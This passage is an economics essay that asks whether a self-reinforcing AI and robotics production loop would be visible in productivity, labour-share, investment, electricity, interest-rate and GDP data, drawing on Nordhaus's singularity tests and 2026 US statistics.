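| Robot output | Growth slows when spending, staff or demand stop rising | Growth continues without more outside effort if the gain is 1 or more | Subsidies, new groups of buyers, changed definitions |
| Robot prices | Fall in line with parts and similar products | Fall further where the newest robots do the work | Cheaper electric-car parts, sales of smaller models |
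| Human hours per robot, whole supply chain | Fall, but more slowly than output rises | Halve each time output doubles, if the loop no longer needs more people | Work moved to suppliers, uncounted remote operators |
| Closure | Rises by value while the same parts stay missing | The list of missing parts gets shorter, and the supply of the rest keeps up | Price changes, takeovers of suppliers |
| Research progress with the same people, chips and money | Slows as improvements get harder to find | Slows less, or speeds up if the gain is above 1 | One-off gains, algorithms that need more chips |
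| Trials of the newest version against the previous one | Little difference in the cost or speed of making the next version | A clear difference that persists over several versions | Too few projects, tasks that suit the AI |
| Withdrawal of the newest AI or robots | Little delay to the next generation | A lasting delay to the next generation | Stored work, lost skills, other changes at the same time |
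| Product of the measured links | Close to 0 | Clearly above 0, and at least 1 if the loop sustains itself | Missing routes, links that do not fit together, changes over time |

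## What would national statistics show, and what do they show now?

A loop strong enough to transform the economy would eventually change a country's productivity, incomes and interest rates. Nordhaus (2017), in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, proposed six tests that should detect such a change as it approaches, and applied them to the United States. He defined a singularity as growth of more than 20% a year. Although a journal published the final version in 2021, his data end between 2012 and 2015, before the current AI boom.

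### Can information replace everything else?

The cost of a standard computation fell by an average of 53% a year between 1940 and 2014. Nordhaus argues that this need not speed up the rest of the economy, because people also need food, and factories also need labour, energy and materials. In his account, the outcome depends on how easily information can replace these other inputs, specifically on whether the elasticity of substitution is above or below 1.

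If consumers spent a growing share of their money on things that rapidly get cheaper, average growth would rise towards the rate at which those things improve. Nordhaus checked 89 categories of American consumer spending, with data going back to 1929, and found that this share has instead tended to fall slightly, which has slowed consumption growth by about 0.1 percentage points a year.

Replacement in production is more powerful, because information capital, such as computers and software, can help to make more of itself. In his model,

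growth of output = α × (improvement of capital + growth of capital) + (1 − α) × growth of labour

where α is capital's share of income. If the elasticity is above 1, α rises towards 1 as capital becomes more abundant, until nearly the whole economy consists of capital producing capital. Growth then accelerates without limit, even though the technology improves at a constant rate. If the elasticity is below 1, α shrinks towards zero and better computers eventually make no difference.

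Nordhaus simulated an economy with a fixed workforce, capital that improves by 10% a year and an elasticity of substitution between capital and labour of 1.25. Growth exceeds the range of his chart after about 70 years. By year 80, wages are tripling every year, even as workers' share of income falls towards zero.

### The six tests

| Sign of an approaching singularity | What Nordhaus found in US data | His verdict |
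|---|---|---|
| Capital easily replaces labour (elasticity above 1) | 0.66 to 1.12 for 1948–2014, depending on the method | Ambiguous |
| Productivity growth rises | TFP growth peaked in the 1950s and averaged 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up about 0.2 points a year since 1990, and nearly 0.5 since 2000 | Positive, but about 100 years away |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | It shrank relative to output by 0.5% a year in 1960–90 and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative |
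| Information capital takes over the capital stock | Information equipment and intellectual property rose from 4.6% in 1960 to 10.1% in 2012 | Positive, but over 100 years away |
| Productivity speeds up outside the computer industry | No general acceleration after 2000 | Negative |

Nordhaus included the last row because official statistics may underestimate how much computers improve. If they did, an airline that bought better computers would seem to produce more from the same inputs, and its measured productivity would grow faster. After 2000, productivity growth sped up in some industries and slowed in others, but heavy users of computers did not stand out.

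That check can't detect unmeasured progress in devices that consumers buy, which make up about 2.5% of GDP. Nordhaus calculated that underestimating their productivity growth by 10 percentage points a year would lower measured growth in the whole economy by only 0.025 points. The correct figure is 0.25 points, which is a quarter of the TFP growth he measured for 2000–14 but far too little to hide an explosion in growth.

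In Nordhaus's simulation, growth passes 20% a year once capital's share of income passes 80%. Extending the recent trend, he found that the United States would reach 80% in 2100, give or take 20 years, and concluded that the singularity is not near. But he extended the trend in a straight line, whereas in his own model capital's share rises faster as growth picks up. The date for information capital also depends heavily on the assumed growth rate. It would take about two centuries to reach 80% of the capital stock at its pace from 1960 to 2012, but less than 40 years if it grew 10% a year faster than other capital.

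### What the tests would miss

The economist Robin Hanson discussed an early version in *Failed Singularity Model*, a post on Overcoming Bias. He thought the evidence against the model was stronger than Nordhaus's count of failed tests suggests, because the best estimates put the elasticity below 1. But he said the model was far from the only possible one of a singularity, and asked whether anyone could find a simple one that fits the data better.

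Jones and Tonetti have since come close to providing one, in which growth can explode even at an elasticity of 0.3. So an elasticity below 1 is less reassuring than Nordhaus's first test suggests.

One commenter in *Are we approaching the singularity?*, an online discussion of Nordhaus's paper, objected that he relies on a small amount of fairly short-term data and a very particular view of what technological change would look like. Another doubted that information capital would ever make up such a large share of total capital while physical capital grew slowly.

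Binder's economy can double every year without any TFP growth. Its capital might shrink relative to output, because plants run round the clock, and it needs too few robots and data centres for information capital to become most of the capital stock. Of Nordhaus's signs, a rising capital share is the only one we could count on seeing. Output per hour of human work would also rise sharply, so labour productivity is a better indicator of a physical explosion than TFP.

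### What has changed since Nordhaus wrote?

US productivity growth has recovered to its long-run average. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026), output per hour in businesses outside farming rose by 2.1% in the year to the third quarter of 2026. It has grown by 2.2% a year since the end of 2019, up from 1.5% a year from 2007 to 2019 and equal to the average since 1947.

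Labour's share of output in the same businesses was 53.0% in the third quarter, the lowest since the series began in 1947. If capital gets the rest, as Nordhaus assumed, its share is 47%. At his rate of 0.47 points a year, it would reach 80% in about 70 years, close to the date he gave. In the whole economy, pay and benefits were 49.6% of gross domestic income, according to Common Dreams' *Combined Income of All US Workers Falls Below 50% of GDP* (2026), down from about 58% in 1970. The year is on course to be the only one since 1929 in which workers received less than half, according to Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026).

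Most of this decline happened before AI could do much office work. GDN Online attributes it mainly to weaker unions and the move of factory jobs abroad, with automation, and possibly AI, contributing more recently. Short-term changes can also mislead. Figures published at the time showed labour's share falling from 53.7% to 52.9% between the first and second quarters of 2026. At that rate, capital's share would reach 80% in about ten years. But after revisions, the third-quarter figure was slightly higher than the one first published for the second quarter.

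Information capital has changed the most. Nordhaus was surprised to find that computers' share of the capital stock had been falling. In the third quarter of 2026, investment in information-processing equipment grew at an annual rate of 37.4%, in software at 9.6% and in research and development at 7.5%, according to Boston 25 News' *US economy grows at brisk 3.4% pace in third quarter* (2026).

In Nordhaus's model, information capital gets better and cheaper, and firms buy so much more of it that their total spending on it still rises. Recent prices do not seem to fit that model. Computer prices had fallen for decades, but in the third quarter they rose at an annual rate of 13.1%, according to National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable*. More expensive chips also raise information capital's share, because Nordhaus valued it at current prices,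 but they are a sign of shortage.

Wages and manufacturing productivity show little sign of acceleration. Real hourly pay rose by only 1.0% over the year, and manufacturing output per hour by 0.4%. Detailed figures on the capital stock and each industry's TFP take longer to appear, so it's too early to see the effects of the 2026 boom in them.

### Separating the investment boom from a loop

American GDP grew at an annual rate of 3.4% in the third quarter of 2026, according to the Bureau of Economic Analysis' *GDP (Advance Estimate), 3rd Quarter 2026* (2026). The average since 1947 is 3.1%, as the economist James Hamilton notes in Econbrowser's *U.S. GDP grows more in Q3* (2026). He adds that AI investment contributed a lot to the growth, but that much of the money was spent on imports.

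Spending on data centres raises GDP whether or not it speeds up later production. If a company spends $10 billion on a data centre, including $6 billion on imported chips, GDP that year is $4 billion higher, even if the company never uses the computers. In Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026), Menzie Chinn calculates that investment in computers and software added about as much to third-quarter growth as imports of computers and chips subtracted. His calculation leaves out the construction of data centres and power stations, which employs people in the United States.

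Imports also make national figures a poor guide to where a loop is running. If American AI companies used chips from Taiwan and robots from China, much of the new production would appear in Taiwan's and China's accounts. World totals would be more informative, but they come out later and vary in quality.

Growth figures could help distinguish the boom from a loop once investment levels off. If companies spent $500 billion on data centres every year, the spending would add nothing to growth after the first year, because it would no longer be rising. Any later acceleration would have to come from how people used the data centres.

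Shortages are another clue. The National Memo commentary reports that construction other than data centres has been falling since the start of 2025, and that businesses in some areas can't find enough builders. A boom makes that shortage worse unless robots can relieve it by doing construction work. But an industrial explosion could also begin with shortages, as Binder expects, so only lasting shortages would be evidence against a loop.

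### Why productivity can dip before it rises

Even very useful data centres might take years to raise measured productivity. The economists Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson call this pattern the productivity J-curve. Before firms can benefit from a new technology, they have to retrain people, reorganise work and develop new products. National accounts include the cost of this work but leave out much of what it creates.

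Suppose a firm has 100 employees who produce 100 units a year, and it assigns five of them to redesigning its processes. Output falls to 95, so measured productivity drops by 5%, even though the five are creating something valuable. Two years later, the new processes are ready, all 100 employees are back at their usual jobs and output is 110. Productivity has risen by almost 16% from its lowest point, but it is only 10% higher than at the start.

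Brynjolfsson and his co-authors estimated that American TFP at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than in the official figures once this hidden investment in computers and software is counted. The gap built up over decades, so it would have changed yearly growth by only a fraction of a percentage point.

The J-curve is a reason to be patient with weak productivity figures while firms are still adopting AI. It also means that a few strong years may only reflect delayed gains from reorganisation, which stop once the reorganisation is complete. The improvement since 2019 could be the start of such gains, from AI or from older software.

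### Electricity, machinery and profits

*Electricity.* On Binder's route from today's economy, the first doubling of electricity output takes four to five years, which is growth of 15–19% a year. World generation has grown by about 3% a year since 2000. China's output roughly tripled between 2000 and 2010, or grew about 12% a year, while it moved millions of people into factories and adopted technology that other countries already had. Those changes can explain very fast growth in a poor country, but 15% a year in the United States or Germany would be hard to explain without a new source of labour. Factories' electricity use is more informative than the total, because data centres can raise the total without any increase in physical production.

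Machinery accounts for 17% of output in Binder's fast-growing economy, compared with 1.1% in the United States today. Rearmament or an export boom might raise the US share by a percentage point or two, but is unlikely to raise it to 10%. If robots were driving factory expansion, output could rise quickly while hours worked stayed flat or fell. In American durable manufacturing, which includes machinery, metals and vehicles, output rose by 3.8% in the year to the third quarter of 2026 while hours rose by 1.9%, so about half of the growth came from people working more hours.

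*Returns on capital.* In Binder's economy with free labour, machines earn about 60% of their own value each year after replacing what wears out. American companies today earn closer to 10%. If ordinary new equipment, such as a steel furnace or a lathe, paid for itself within a year or two, that would be stronger evidence of a loop than high profits at a few chip firms. Those profits would not be enough, since any supplier of something scarce can charge a lot for it.

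### Would interest rates reveal it in advance?

If a company could earn 60% a year from new machines, it would gladly borrow at 20%, and few people would lend to anybody at 2%. Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and Zachary Mazlish argued in 2023 that long-term interest rates should therefore rise before an explosion began. People who expect to be much richer soon have less reason to save, so borrowers must offer them more. In the standard formula,

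*r* = ρ + θ*g*

where *r* is the interest rate after inflation, ρ (rho) is people's impatience, *g* is the growth they expect in their consumption, and θ (theta) measures how quickly extra money loses its value to them as they get richer. If ρ is 1% and θ is 1, expected growth of 2% gives an interest rate of 3%, and expected growth of 30% gives 31%. Chow and his co-authors add that people who expected AI to kill them would also see little point in saving. Because long-term rates were low, they concluded that markets did not expect either outcome within about 30 years.

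Nordhaus predicts the opposite, that interest rates and returns on capital would fall to zero as growth accelerated. This seems to contradict his equations, in which each unit of capital produces more and more output.

A stronger objection is that long-term rates barely reflect outcomes that investors consider possible but unlikely. Suppose short-term rates after inflation will be 2% for ten years, and then either stay there or jump to 30% for the next twenty. If investors were certain of the jump, a 30-year bond would have to yield about 21%. If they thought it had a 50% chance, the yield would be only 4.3%, and at 10% it would be 2.35%, ignoring any extra return for risk. A ten-year bond would yield 2% in every case. The 30-year bond would be nearly worthless if rates jumped, but a 10% chance of that lowers its price today by only about 10%. Low rates are therefore good evidence that investors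 don't confidently expect an explosion, but not that they dismiss the possibility.

Investors could also be wrong. Someone who bets against 30-year bonds may lose money for years before the bet pays off, so the few who expect an explosion may not move the price much. Workers who fear losing their jobs to AI might save more, which would push interest rates down.

The yield on ten-year US government bonds has risen by about one percentage point in the past year. The National Memo commentary reports that most people attribute the rise to AI spending, but suggests that investors may instead expect the central bank to keep rates higher. Because these yields also include expected inflation, a rise in yields on 30-year inflation-protected bonds would be more informative, though heavy government borrowing could cause that too.

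### Why GDP could miss the explosion, or notice it late

GDP weights each product by how much people spend on it. Suppose households spend 20% of their money on machine-made goods and 80% on services that people provide, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 between them. If the output of goods doubled every year and services grew by 1%, GDP would grow by 12% in the first year but by less than 2% in the fifth. By then factories would be producing 32 times as many goods, but cost disease would have cut their share of spending to less than 1%. GDP would capture more of the growth if owners kept buying machines to make more machines, because spending on investment would stay high.

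Improvements in product quality are also hard to measure. If this year's robot costs the same as last year's but does twice as much work, statisticians should count it as two of the old ones. According to Nordhaus, the Bureau of Labor Statistics made no explicit adjustment for improvements in mobile phones in 2016, even though a phone camera that cost about $20 to make was as good as a separate camera costing $100–200.

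New industries also start too small to affect national statistics noticeably. Judging by IDC's figures, humanoid robot makers had sales of about $740 million in the first half of 2026, roughly 0.001% of world output. If their sales doubled every year, they would first add a full percentage point to world growth in the eleventh year. Even if sales kept doubling every five or six months, that would take four to five years.

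Revisions can then change the first estimates substantially. In August 2026, the Bureau of Economic Analysis put growth in the second quarter at 1.5% a year, but by October it had raised its estimate to 2.2%. That 0.7-point revision is as large as the yearly boost to productivity that Aghion and Bunel expect from AI. In March, the Bureau of Labor Statistics lowered its count of hours worked as far back as 2024, which helped raise its estimate of productivity growth since 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

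### Which readings should change people's minds?

Sceptics should take the idea of a loop more seriously if output per person in a rich country grew by more than 10% a year for five years without people working longer hours. No country already using the most advanced technology has done that in peacetime. The case would be stronger if factories' electricity use grew just as fast, because a boom in software or share prices could not explain that increase. Falling prices for chips and machinery would help to rule out a shortage. If growth kept accelerating after AI investment levelled off, a spending boom would also be a less likely explanation.

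Growth of 4 or 5% a year would be much harder to interpret, because it could come from rising investment, delayed gains from reorganisation or a weak self-improvement loop. Measurements inside factories and laboratories would be more useful for telling these causes apart than another year of GDP figures.

The case for a self-improvement loop would be weaker if AI investment stayed high for ten years while productivity growth remained near 2% and factories still needed more workers to expand. It would also be weaker if chip prices kept rising, since that would suggest that production couldn't keep up with demand. Ordinary figures in 2027 would be much weaker evidence against it, because the industries involved are still small and most firms have had little time to reorganise.

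Binder's calculation is harder to test. It gives no date for full automation, so ordinary growth today is consistent with it. But several years of 3% growth in physical production would be strong evidence against it if robots could do nearly every job in mining, construction, manufacturing and power generation at a competitive cost, and owners were reinvesting most of the output.
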